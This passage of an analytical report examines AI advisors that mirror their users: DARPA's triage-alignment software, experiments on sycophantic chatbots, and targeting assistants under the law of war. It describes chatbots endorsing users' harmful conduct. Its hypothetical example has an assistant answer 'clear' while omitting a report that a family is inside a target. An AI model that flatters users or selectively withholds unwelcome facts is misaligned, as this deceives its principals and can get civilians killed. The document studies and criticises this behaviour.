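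This is a good defence of the experiments but a weaker one of the systems they may lead to. I-Connect007's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* reports that, if the technology succeeds, its framework will inform future operational systems. In its call, DARPA also anticipated that service members would tune such software in the field. Triage software is not a weapon, so states' legal reviews of new weapons would not obviously catch a bad setting.

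Defenders can also cite the programme's premise that it deals only with cases that have no right answer. This is convincing for the search-or-stay case but not for the thief. When experts disagree about a case, the law may have left it open, or some of the experts may not know the law or may be willing to break it. A survey of medics cannot show which of these explains the disagreement.

The best reply is probably that medics already have these tendencies and nobody normally measures them. In the Moment turns a hidden preference for one's own unit into a number that a commander or a lawyer can see and change. Cohn and colleagues want personal profiles to be limited so that they "complement rather than override doctrinal baselines".

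Setting affiliation focus to zero would not make the nearest-match method neutral. Treating the comrade scores high on affiliation and treating the stranger scores low, so with a target of zero the software would always choose the stranger, even when the comrade was dying. A low merit target would favour the thief over his victim even if the victim were worse hurt. The designers would have to remove both attributes from the target, rank the patients by medical need first, and use personal priorities only for choices the law leaves open, such as whether to search or stay.

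That version would answer most of the legal objection and still mirror the medic in a way many people would find reasonable. Medics might like it less, though. Merit and affiliation were two of the four attributes behind the 85% result, and some participants may have preferred the aligned AI because it matched their view of who deserved help. A trial without those two attributes would show how much of the preference remained.

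## Experiments on advice that agrees with the person who asks

In DARPA's trials, medics trusted software more when it decided as they would, but nobody measured whether it improved their decisions. Other researchers have tested what agreeable advice does to people's judgement, mostly with chatbots and members of the public. Their results conflict more than you would expect from the worry about sycophancy, largely because the studies compare agreeable advice with different baselines.

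### Chatbots that take the user's side

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Stanford. The team gave 11 language models requests for personal advice and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. *Science* published the final version under the same title, with an extra experiment (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

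In the final paper, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of 3,027 general questions. The paper puts the models' rate 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points and would put the models at about 87%. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

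These rates for the general questions and the harmful statements count only answers that took a clear side. The median model took a clear side on 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so the 48-point gap applies to a minority of its answers.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between approving and disapproving advice on a seven-point scale.

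| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving advice. Participants rated approving advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for more. Telling them that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and participants who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more.

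The experiments had no neutral group, which is an important gap. In the live chat, the developers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore compare hearing that you were right with hearing that you were wrong, and we can't tell from them how either group would have felt with no advice. Some or even most of the difference may come from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval.

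### What changes when the alternative is no advice

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 US adults ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which choice they were leaning towards. They then made some decisions alone, some after a short chat with an ordinary chatbot, and some after a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in that choice.

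The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot still narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push the groups further apart.

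More sycophancy made a difference. With the second chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap between the groups was about the same as with no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect a chatbot to lean their way and discount its advice accordingly. They can still learn from what remains, and more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's points went against the user. On this account, sycophancy does harm when it exceeds what the user is used to. Consistent with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less.

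Across the tasks and both chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments went with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that trend continued to an advisor that raised only supporting points, the two groups would end up about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than with no advice. This is a large extrapolation, and nobody in the experiment used such an advisor, but it suggests that the reassuring result depends on the chatbot raising some points that don't support the person's view.

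An earlier experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four polarised political issues had similar results. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard chatbots did not change people's attitudes, but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

The two main studies' results on what people like also seem to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an approving chatbot to a condemning one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinarily agreeable one. People may well want an advisor that is on their side without wanting one that never objects.

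Models have apparently not changed much in this respect since Cheng and colleagues ran their tests in 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models, including some from September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They found that every model, on average, raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

### Surer, but no closer to the answer

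*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a much worse result from an ordinary chatbot. The study showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12 but can tell from 2-8-14 that the guess is wrong.

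| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To fit the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Picking true examples that happened to fit that guess was enough to produce this result, without flattery or false statements.

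Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational person who has no bias towards confirming evidence. The person gives each hypothesis *h* a probability p(*h*) and tells the chatbot one of them, *h\**, chosen in proportion to those probabilities. An independent advisor would draw its next example from the world, but a sycophantic one draws it from p(*d*|*h\**), the distribution of examples that would appear if *h\** were true. Averaged over the hypotheses the person might have named, this is the distribution of examples the person already expected. The average belief after the update is therefore still p(*h*), and a population of such people would learn nothing overall. But each individual keeps receiving examples made to fit their own *h\**, takes them for independent evidence, and grows more certain of *h\**.

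*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations of rational users talking with chatbots. With an impartial chatbot, users very rarely became convinced of something false. A chatbot that made things up without regard to the user's view misled some users, but one that made things up to please them misled significantly more, at every level of sycophancy above zero.

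The puzzle took most people about five minutes and had no stakes, so its numbers probably don't carry over to serious work. It is also a harsher test than Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, because the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence. A chatbot that discusses a tax bill can mention a fact the user had missed. Some official work is more like the puzzle. A fraud inspector who asks an assistant to pull the relevant records from a claimant's file may get only records that fit the suspicion in the question. Each record would be genuine, so checking them one by one would not reveal what the assistant had left out.

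### An advisor with the user's values and the opposite answer

An advisor can share someone's reasons without sharing their conclusion, but these experiments mostly don't distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation.

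Three chatbots advised each person on every dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons that mattered less to the person. The third used the person's values to argue for the other option. For example, it might advise someone who cared more about friends than achievement to stay home, arguing that looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself.

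Participants most often wanted to ask the third chatbot, which got 40% of their choices, against 31% for the one that matched them completely and 29% for the one that shared only their conclusion. This is some evidence that people want advice to do more than repeat their own views, although an even split would have given each chatbot 33%.

However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do, which weakens the measure. Someone who valued friendship more might still have meant to stay home, in which case the "opposite" advisor agreed with them. The third chatbot was also not usefully independent, because the user's profile still determined its recommendation, only in reverse. It would have argued against the user's option even when that option was clearly better.

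Participants then chose among the same chatbots to handle new tasks, including replying to a hostile public comment and screening job candidates, without seeing how each chatbot would do so. Compared with the advice stage, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the chatbot that shared only the person's reasons towards the one that matched completely, though no chatbot was a clear favourite. This may be because people can ignore advice they dislike but have to accept what a chatbot does once they hand over a task. The tasks and the information available also differed between the stages, so the shift may have other causes.

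People refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message, and 38% of choices about whom to let act. The cleanest comparison is between consulting and acting, which used the same six tasks. People with the most lopsided values refused a drafted message 41% of the time, compared with 16% for people with the most balanced values. Lopsided values are the easiest to match, but the people who hold them may be the least likely to want a close match.

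The medics in DARPA's trials had to choose one of two AIs, so they could not refuse both. Participants in Park and colleagues' study often refused every chatbot on offer, even though one matched both their values and the option those values favoured.

A matching decision can raise trust even among people who cannot judge whether the decision is good. For the triage pilot, Smith and colleagues deliberately recruited 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant made a triage choice and then read what another decision-maker had chosen in a similar case. When the two choices matched, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. If half of participants would otherwise have rated their trust above a given level, a match would raise that share to about 65%.

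Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw an explanation. They conclude that explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the decision, but their statistical test of that combination found no significant effect. Untrained participants had little basis for judging triage decisions, so their extra trust mostly shows that people can trust an advisor because it resembles them, even when they can't tell whether it is competent.

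### Officials and the advice they expect

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a member of the public deciding about a quarrel, a puzzle or a small sum of money. The effects could be weaker for officials. A benefits officer usually has written criteria to apply, and the officer's self-respect is rarely at stake in a claimant's case the way it is in an argument with a sister. The effects in Cheng and colleagues' work also shrank by about half or more between the first imagined dispute and the real ones, so even for lay people the largest figures probably overstate what happens outside a survey.

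The older research on officials is mostly about when they follow advice. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. The experiments tested for automation bias and for what they call "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice when it matches stereotypes about a group and to set it aside when it does not. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, repeated that result and also found selective adherence, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

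The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this was because the Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Civil servants would have been unusually alert to such advice. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that civil servants are less prone to the bias, or that the earlier result was due to chance. If the scandal was the reason, the protection may fade as people forget it.

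Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found a related pattern in a later experiment with Dutch police officers, published in 2023 as *Just like I thought*. The officers trusted and followed recommendations from a mock predictive-policing system when these fitted their own professional judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Following such recommendations was not necessarily a mistake, because professional intuition is often right. An officer who ignores a bad recommendation because it looks wrong is doing what a human-in-the-loop rule requires.

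The same habit makes an advisor less able to correct the officer. An officer who sets aside unwelcome advice loses most of the benefit of an independent advisor, but a supervisor can later ask why the officer rejected it. A mirroring advisor seldom gives unwelcome advice, so the supervisor would seldom have a rejection to ask about. The police result gives some reason to think that trained officials would readily accept a mirroring advisor, but it does not show that the advisor would make their decisions worse. None of these experiments gave officials a sycophantic chatbot for their real work and compared the outcomes.

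### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common remedy is to have the person write down a judgement before seeing the advice, then make a final decision. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) used this order with 62 US military cadets, who had spent three months in command exercises with either a humanoid robot or a human as their advisor. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

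After recording a first answer, the cadets read their advisor's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario favoured sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 (48%) changed their answer. The same advisor then recommended protecting civilians instead, even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first answer. Of all 62 cadets, about a third finished more protective of civilians than they began, and only one finished less protective.

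Writing down a judgement first did not stop cadets from changing it. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because no group saw the advice before answering. No group answered three times without advice either, so some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that they should. Their opinion of the advisor seems to have mattered little. One cadet objected that the robot "does not know moral correctness", yet cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate with the robot (49%) as with the human advisor (48%).

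These participants were trainees with an average age of 19, and an experienced officer might be harder to sway. But they knew their advisor and were training for this kind of decision, so they are closer to the people covered by military rules than Cheng and colleagues' participants are.

The more dependable benefit of deciding first is that it leaves a record of the person's initial answer. Someone who saw only a cadet's final answer and the last recommendation would often find that they agreed, and couldn't tell that the cadet had held a different view a few minutes earlier. An organisation that keeps first answers can count these changes, and its auditors can check for correlated errors.

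But deciding first helps much less if the advisor is told what the person decided. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants stated their leaning before the chat, and the suggested opening message then included it. In Batista and Griffiths's puzzle, the person's guess also gave the chatbot this information, and people did best when the chatbot's replies did not depend on it. A sensible procedure would therefore hide the first judgement from the advisor until it has given its own answer. This would deal with ordinary sycophancy, which needs a cue from the user, but not with software that already has a profile of the user, such as a triage tool built to match a medic's scores, because that software can predict the judgement without seeing it.

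### Advisors trained on one expert's weaknesses

The same kind of personal data could instead be used to correct a person's mistakes. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) propose an advisor that learns where an individual expert tends to go wrong and helps there. The expert decides first, as radiologists already do with some commercial software for reading chest X-rays. The advisor then either offers a recommendation or gives none.

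Wolczynski and colleagues start from the fact that advice can improve a decision only by contradicting it. An advisor that is less accurate overall can therefore be more useful to a particular expert if it is right in the cases the expert gets wrong. To train such an advisor, they estimate how likely the expert is to be right on a given case, and how likely the expert is to accept a contradiction given the expert's and the advisor's confidence. They also set a penalty for the time and effort each disagreement takes. The advisor learns to give advice only when the expected improvement outweighs that penalty.

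In a simplified example with invented numbers, the advisor is right in 80% of its disagreements with the expert on some type of yes-or-no case. If the expert accepts a share *a* of the advisor's contradictions, regardless of which ones are correct, each contradiction adds an average of *a* × (0.8 − 0.2) correct decisions. This is 0.3 for an expert who accepts half of them and 0.06 for one who accepts a tenth. If the hospital values the time lost to each contradiction at 0.1 of a correct decision, the advisor will contradict the first expert but not the second.

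Wolczynski and colleagues tested a working version in simulations that combined real data with modelled human behaviour. It either added more value than the alternatives or left the expert's results no worse than they would have been alone. Advisors trained for their own accuracy, the most common kind, caused the largest losses. The results are promising, but the simulated experts behaved as the researchers' model assumed, and real experts might change their habits once they knew software was tracking their weaknesses.

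The advisor's silence is also a problem for oversight. In the invented example, the expert who most resists correction receives the least. That expert's files would look to an inspector much like those of someone whose advisor always agreed. A designer can lower the cost setting so that the advisor speaks more often, and Wolczynski and colleagues' method allows a cost of zero. When a decision affects someone else, such as a patient, the expert probably should not choose the setting.

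The method also needs cases with known right answers to identify where the expert goes wrong. It could help a radiologist who tends to miss small fractures, but it cannot find a weakness in how a commander weighs soldiers' lives against civilians'.

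## Targeting assistants and the commander's duties under the law of war

An officer who approves an air strike has to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' within limits set by the law of war. AI now helps to prepare many of these decisions. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). In the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude model built in. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the system identified priority targets and helped select munitions for them.

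### What an attacker has to check

Additional Protocol I places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not joined the protocol, but broadly similar rules bind it as customary law. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Under Article 52, an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. When in doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use, attackers must presume that it is not.

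Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. They must warn of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

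Proportionality is the last of the three duties. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They give no number or formula for judging what is excessive.

These articles seem to require independent evidence, though none of them requires the commander to consult an advisor. Verifying a belief means testing it against something that could show it to be false, and an answer that depends on what the commander already believes cannot do that.

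In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy gives the example of software that looks for threats by tracking how people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian because its training data included no one with an unusual gait. Greipl expects such mistakes to go unnoticed when the output fits the decision-maker's own assumptions. An officer who also finds the person's walk suspicious would take the flag as confirmation, although neither the suspicion nor the flag is evidence that the person is a fighter.

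The word "feasible" gives attackers some discretion. Human Rights Watch cites a treaty definition under which it means what is practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The organization argues that a party may not adopt an AI tool that shortens the time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping them. The same reasoning seems to imply that an army that issues an assistant known to agree with its users should not be able to count that agreement as a check.

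### The reasonable commander

The protocol does not define "excessive", so courts needed a way to judge a commander's estimate. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a test in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Judges must consider whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this imagined person the reasonable military commander.

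Judges apply the test by comparing the harm and the advantage that the attacker could expect when deciding to strike, whatever the strike actually did. Germany declared when it ratified the protocol that hindsight must not count against the person responsible. But a strike does not pass the test just because it also hit soldiers. In the Galić case, half the victims of one shelling were soldiers, and the judges still found that the expected civilian harm had clearly been excessive.

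The standard takes account of the commander's situation and information, and the ICRC's commentary on the protocol allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, so two reasonable commanders could disagree about the same strike. But a commander's own tolerance for civilian deaths, however sincere, does not set the standard. An assistant tuned to a commander predicts what that commander would accept, while the legal test is what a reasonable commander could accept. For most commanders on most days, the two answers are probably the same. They differ when a commander is unusually willing to accept civilian deaths, and that commander's assistant would be the least likely to flag the problem.

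### "Confirm that the building is clear"

In Kwik's example from the Asser Institute, an assistant reports that a target is clear although a family has just moved in. The example shows how all of this could go wrong in a few minutes. Suppose the target is a warehouse where the enemy stores rockets. The officer saw no civilians in yesterday's drone footage and asks the assistant to confirm that the warehouse is clear.

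The request contains the answer the officer hopes for. The assistant has access to yesterday's footage and to an hour-old report of people carrying bedding inside. If its training has made it tend to agree, it might answer "clear", describe the footage and leave out the report, or mention the report at the end as unconfirmed. The last two answers would contain no false statement for the officer to catch.

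The officer approves the strike. The officer may have met the duty to verify the target, because a warehouse full of rockets remains a military objective even when a family is sheltering in it. But not knowing about the family undermines the other two duties. An officer who thinks no civilians are present has no reason to use a smaller bomb, issue a warning or wait for people to leave. Almost any military advantage also outweighs an expected civilian harm of zero. The officer would have a duty to cancel the strike if the family's presence became apparent, but was relying on the assistant to report it.

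Verification could also have failed if the target had been a house that the enemy was thought to be using. A report that a family had moved in should raise doubt about the military use, and doubt triggers the presumption that a house is civilian. If the assistant has removed that doubt, the officer will not apply the presumption.

A hypothetical example shows how little such an answer is worth. Suppose officers ask about 1,000 buildings they believe are empty, but 100 are occupied.

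| | Assistant that ignores the officer's expectation | Assistant that leans towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied buildings it flags (of 100) | 80 | 20 |
| Empty buildings it wrongly flags (of 900) | 45 | 18 |
| Buildings it reports as clear | 875 | 962 |
| Share of "clear" buildings that are occupied | 2.3% | 8.3% |

Before consulting an assistant, an officer faces a 10% chance that civilians are inside. A "clear" from the first assistant lowers this to 2.3%, but a "clear" from the second lowers it only to 8.3%, and one from a perfect mirror would leave it at 10%. An officer who mistakes the second assistant for the first will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three. Officers may prefer the second assistant because it raises fewer false alarms.

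### Kwik's remedies

In the paper's abstract, the Asser Institute's Kwik distinguishes short-term harm, when sycophancy worsens officers' existing biases, from long-term harm, when the whole organisation comes to trust the system too much. The long-term harm seems plausible given research at the Wharton business school, cited by Defense One (2026), in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results.

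Kwik proposes changes to both the software and its users. Developers can train models on language in which someone challenges a wrong assumption. They can also use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty, to penalise answers that agree with a user's inaccurate view. Limiting the penalty to inaccurate views is important because a model penalised for every agreement would learn to contradict officers who were right.

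Developers can apply the penalty only when they know the right answer. They can write a practice file in which a family has moved into a warehouse and check whether the model mentions it. But when reasonable commanders disagree about whether five expected deaths would be excessive, developers have no right answer to check against. The software remedy therefore works much better when a model mirrors the commander's factual beliefs than when it mirrors the commander's values.

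For users, Kwik recommends teaching officers and commanders about the risk and training them to avoid wording that tends to make an assistant agree with them. In the warehouse example, the officer could ask who has been seen entering in the past day and when anyone last looked. Kwik considers this training necessary because developers cannot fully eliminate sycophancy. Kwik also outlines procedures to limit the damage when an assistant is sycophantic anyway.

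Neutral wording will not help much if the assistant was used during a week of planning, or has the strike order in its files, and can infer what the officer wants to hear. A second officer could ask the question in a new session that has no access to the plan. This would take a few minutes, which are usually available before a strike on a warehouse but not before one on a rocket launcher that is about to move.

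Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, would probably consider all of this secondary. Khlaaf argues that the debate about human oversight distracts from the more basic problem that generative AI makes things up and is too inaccurate for targeting. If so, removing sycophancy would make an assistant candid, but it would still often be wrong. That would be some improvement, since an officer is more likely to question an error that contradicts their expectations.

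### When a judgement becomes a number

Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that decision-support systems could turn proportionality from a legal and ethical judgement into a calculation. Armies were moving in this direction before AI. Dorsey's example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. It was meant to settle who decides, but a commander who knows that the cut-off is ten can easily come to see nine as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

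Decision-support tools can contribute to a proportionality judgement in two ways, and mirroring affects each differently. Some tools only supply information, such as an estimate of how many people are within range of the blast. The commander still decides, but the tool affects which facts the commander considers. A tool that mirrors the commander will tend to supply facts that favour the verdict the commander was already leaning towards.

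Other tools recommend whether to judge a strike proportionate. A machine-learning tool bases that recommendation on statistical patterns in earlier cases, whereas a commander is supposed to work with legal and intelligence staff to apply the law to the facts of the particular strike. The tool's recommendation therefore isn't a proportionality assessment, even if it is labeled as one, and there is a good argument that such tools are unfit for this purpose whether or not they mirror anyone.

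A tool that learns from one commander's decisions can also turn that commander's habits into advice. For example, if the commander spends a year approving strikes on mid-level targets when the estimate is six civilian deaths or fewer, and rejecting the rest, the tool learns to recommend approval up to six. That threshold reflects the commander's past approvals, including any unlawful ones, and doesn't show whether six deaths would be excessive for the next target. Each time the commander follows the advice, the tool gains another example supporting it. Senior officers set the old cut-off values and could change them, but nobody chose this threshold, and the commander may not know it exists.

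There is a case for letting a targeting assistant mirror its commander. Proportionality limits the civilian harm an attack may be expected to cause, and a commander may choose to stay well below that limit. An assistant that had learned a cautious commander's priorities could apply the same caution to plans that junior officers draw up while the commander is asleep. That seems reasonable, since the commander answers for those plans.

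This argument is convincing as long as something other than the commander's habits sets the limit on civilian harm. The law also leaves less room for personal preference than the margin of judgement suggests. Even when a strike would be proportionate, Article 57 requires the attacker to minimise civilian harm as far as feasible. A commander who would accept six deaths must still look for a way to cause none, but nothing prompts an assistant that treats six as acceptable to search for one.

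### Staffs that agree with the commander

The Chinese military has come to share this fear. In June 2026, its official newspaper, PLA Daily, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat". According to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article warned that such systems could reinforce users' prejudices, enclose them in "information cocoons", and validate choices a commander had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. The newspaper expected this to cause more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage, and called for action to prevent it.

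Commanders received advice that mirrored their own views long before they had software. Staff officers depend on their commander for promotion, and many learn which reports are welcome. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes a Chinese system in which subordinates filter intelligence to fit the leadership's views. If human staffs already do this, critics of mirroring assistants have to explain how the software makes the problem worse.

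One difference is that a staff has several members. An intelligence officer, a pilot and a lawyer may all want to please the commander, but they have read different reports and have different professional reputations to protect. The law also applies to them directly. Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so an officer who knows about the family but reports the warehouse clear may face punishment, which gives the officer a reason to speak up that software doesn't have.

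Software can also replace conversations in which someone might have objected. Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told an army convention that "Chat and I are really close lately". Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Taylor used a chatbot for personal decisions and encouraged subordinates to do the same. The journal advises that AI does not replace a staff. Nothing suggests that Taylor used the chatbot for targeting, but a commander who always has an agreeable assistant at hand may have less reason to consult a colonel who might disagree.

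On the other hand, a failure to report unwelcome facts may be easier to correct in software than in officers. An assistant has no career to protect, and if developers manage to train one that reports such facts, they can give the same version to every headquarters faster than anyone could retrain thousands of ambitious officers. On a timid staff, a well-trained assistant might then report unwelcome facts more readily than any of the officers.

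This would work only if the assistant had accurate information. Lim (2026) notes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that decision-support systems often rely on reports written by people. If Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers have frightened units into reporting what their leaders want to hear, the AI will be working from distorted reports. Systems that rely mainly on sensors are much less exposed to this problem. Lim searched PLA Daily's coverage from 2018 to mid-2026 and found well over a hundred articles that discussed AI alongside data integrity, but none that connected the pressure to misreport with the quality of the data military AI uses.

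Together, the two problems could lead a commander to hear the same view three times, from a unit's report, from the staff's briefing and from an assistant that has processed both. Meanwhile, the number of PLA Daily articles asserting that the human commander has the final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, by Lim's count.

### No incident traced to a mirroring advisor

No public investigation appears to have traced a wrongful strike to an assistant that mirrored its user. The best-known cases of AI in targeting point to a different failure, in which officers accept a system's output rather than having their own views repeated back to them. Human Rights Watch relays reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that nominated tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, often only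 confirming that the target was male.

The deadliest recent case is also a poor example of an AI advisor mirroring the decision-maker, because nothing made public suggests that an assistant gave an officer the answer the officer wanted. During the Iran campaign, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials, including one in Newsweek in November 2026, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

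The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that mirroring is harmless. If an assistant mirrored an officer's mistake, the file would show them in agreement, much as it would after a sound decision. Investigators would need the officer's exact questions and the material the assistant had but left out to tell the difference, and armed forces rarely publish either.

### What the commander knew

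A careless attack can breach Article 57 without being a crime. The state is responsible for the breach, but to convict a commander, a prosecutor must prove a culpable state of mind. In Galić, the ICTY required proof that the accused launched a disproportionate attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that made excessive civilian casualties likely. The judges held that "wilfully" in the crime of attacking civilians includes recklessness but excludes negligence.

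The officer in the warehouse example believed that nobody was inside, so on these principles probably committed no crime. Article 32 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court supports this conclusion. It excludes criminal responsibility when a mistake of fact means that the accused lacked the required state of mind, and it does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. A sycophantic assistant could therefore lead to a family's death and a breach of the state's duties without anyone being guilty of a crime. The same could happen after a human staff officer's honest error, but that officer could be questioned about it.

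Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges are less likely to believe in an unreasonable mistake, and a very unreasonable one may amount to recklessness. The defence would say that the officer checked and received a clear answer from a system the army had issued for the purpose, which makes the mistake look more reasonable. The prosecution would produce the log, which shows a leading question and an hour-old report that the officer could have opened.

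The assistant's agreement should probably count for little on either side. The Galić test depends on whether the commander made reasonable use of the available information, and a report that a single search would have found was presumably available. How the assistant came to agree matters mainly because of what the commander knew about it. An officer who was never warned about sycophancy has a fair excuse for trusting the answer. The training that Kwik recommends would weaken that excuse, so it could increase officers' legal exposure while improving their decisions. A commander who knew that the assistant was tuned to match them would find it hardest to present its agreement as a second opinion.

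Commanders may also be liable for crimes that their forces commit. This doctrine, called command responsibility, applies to people under the commander, so a targeting assistant does not count as a subordinate. The Case Matrix Network's guide to what prosecutors must prove in international cases lists ways to show that a commander must have known about the crimes, including evidence that they were widely known or that someone had told the commander about the crime scenes. According to the guide, the prosecutor must also show that the commander failed to take "necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes.

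An agreeable assistant could also interfere with this kind of knowledge. A general who believes that the troops behave well might ask for a summary of the month's incident reports and receive one that plays down a series of shootings at a checkpoint. The general may then truthfully deny having known about them. But Article 86 of the protocol also covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was happening. Unread reports in the general's own system could well qualify, even if the general had seen only a reassuring summary.

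### Legal advisers under Article 82

The protocol does require states, under Article 82, to ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the protocol. The ICRC's *Legal advisers in armed forces* explains that these advisers can give an opinion on planned operations and remind commanders of their obligations, but the commander keeps the leading role and the responsibility.

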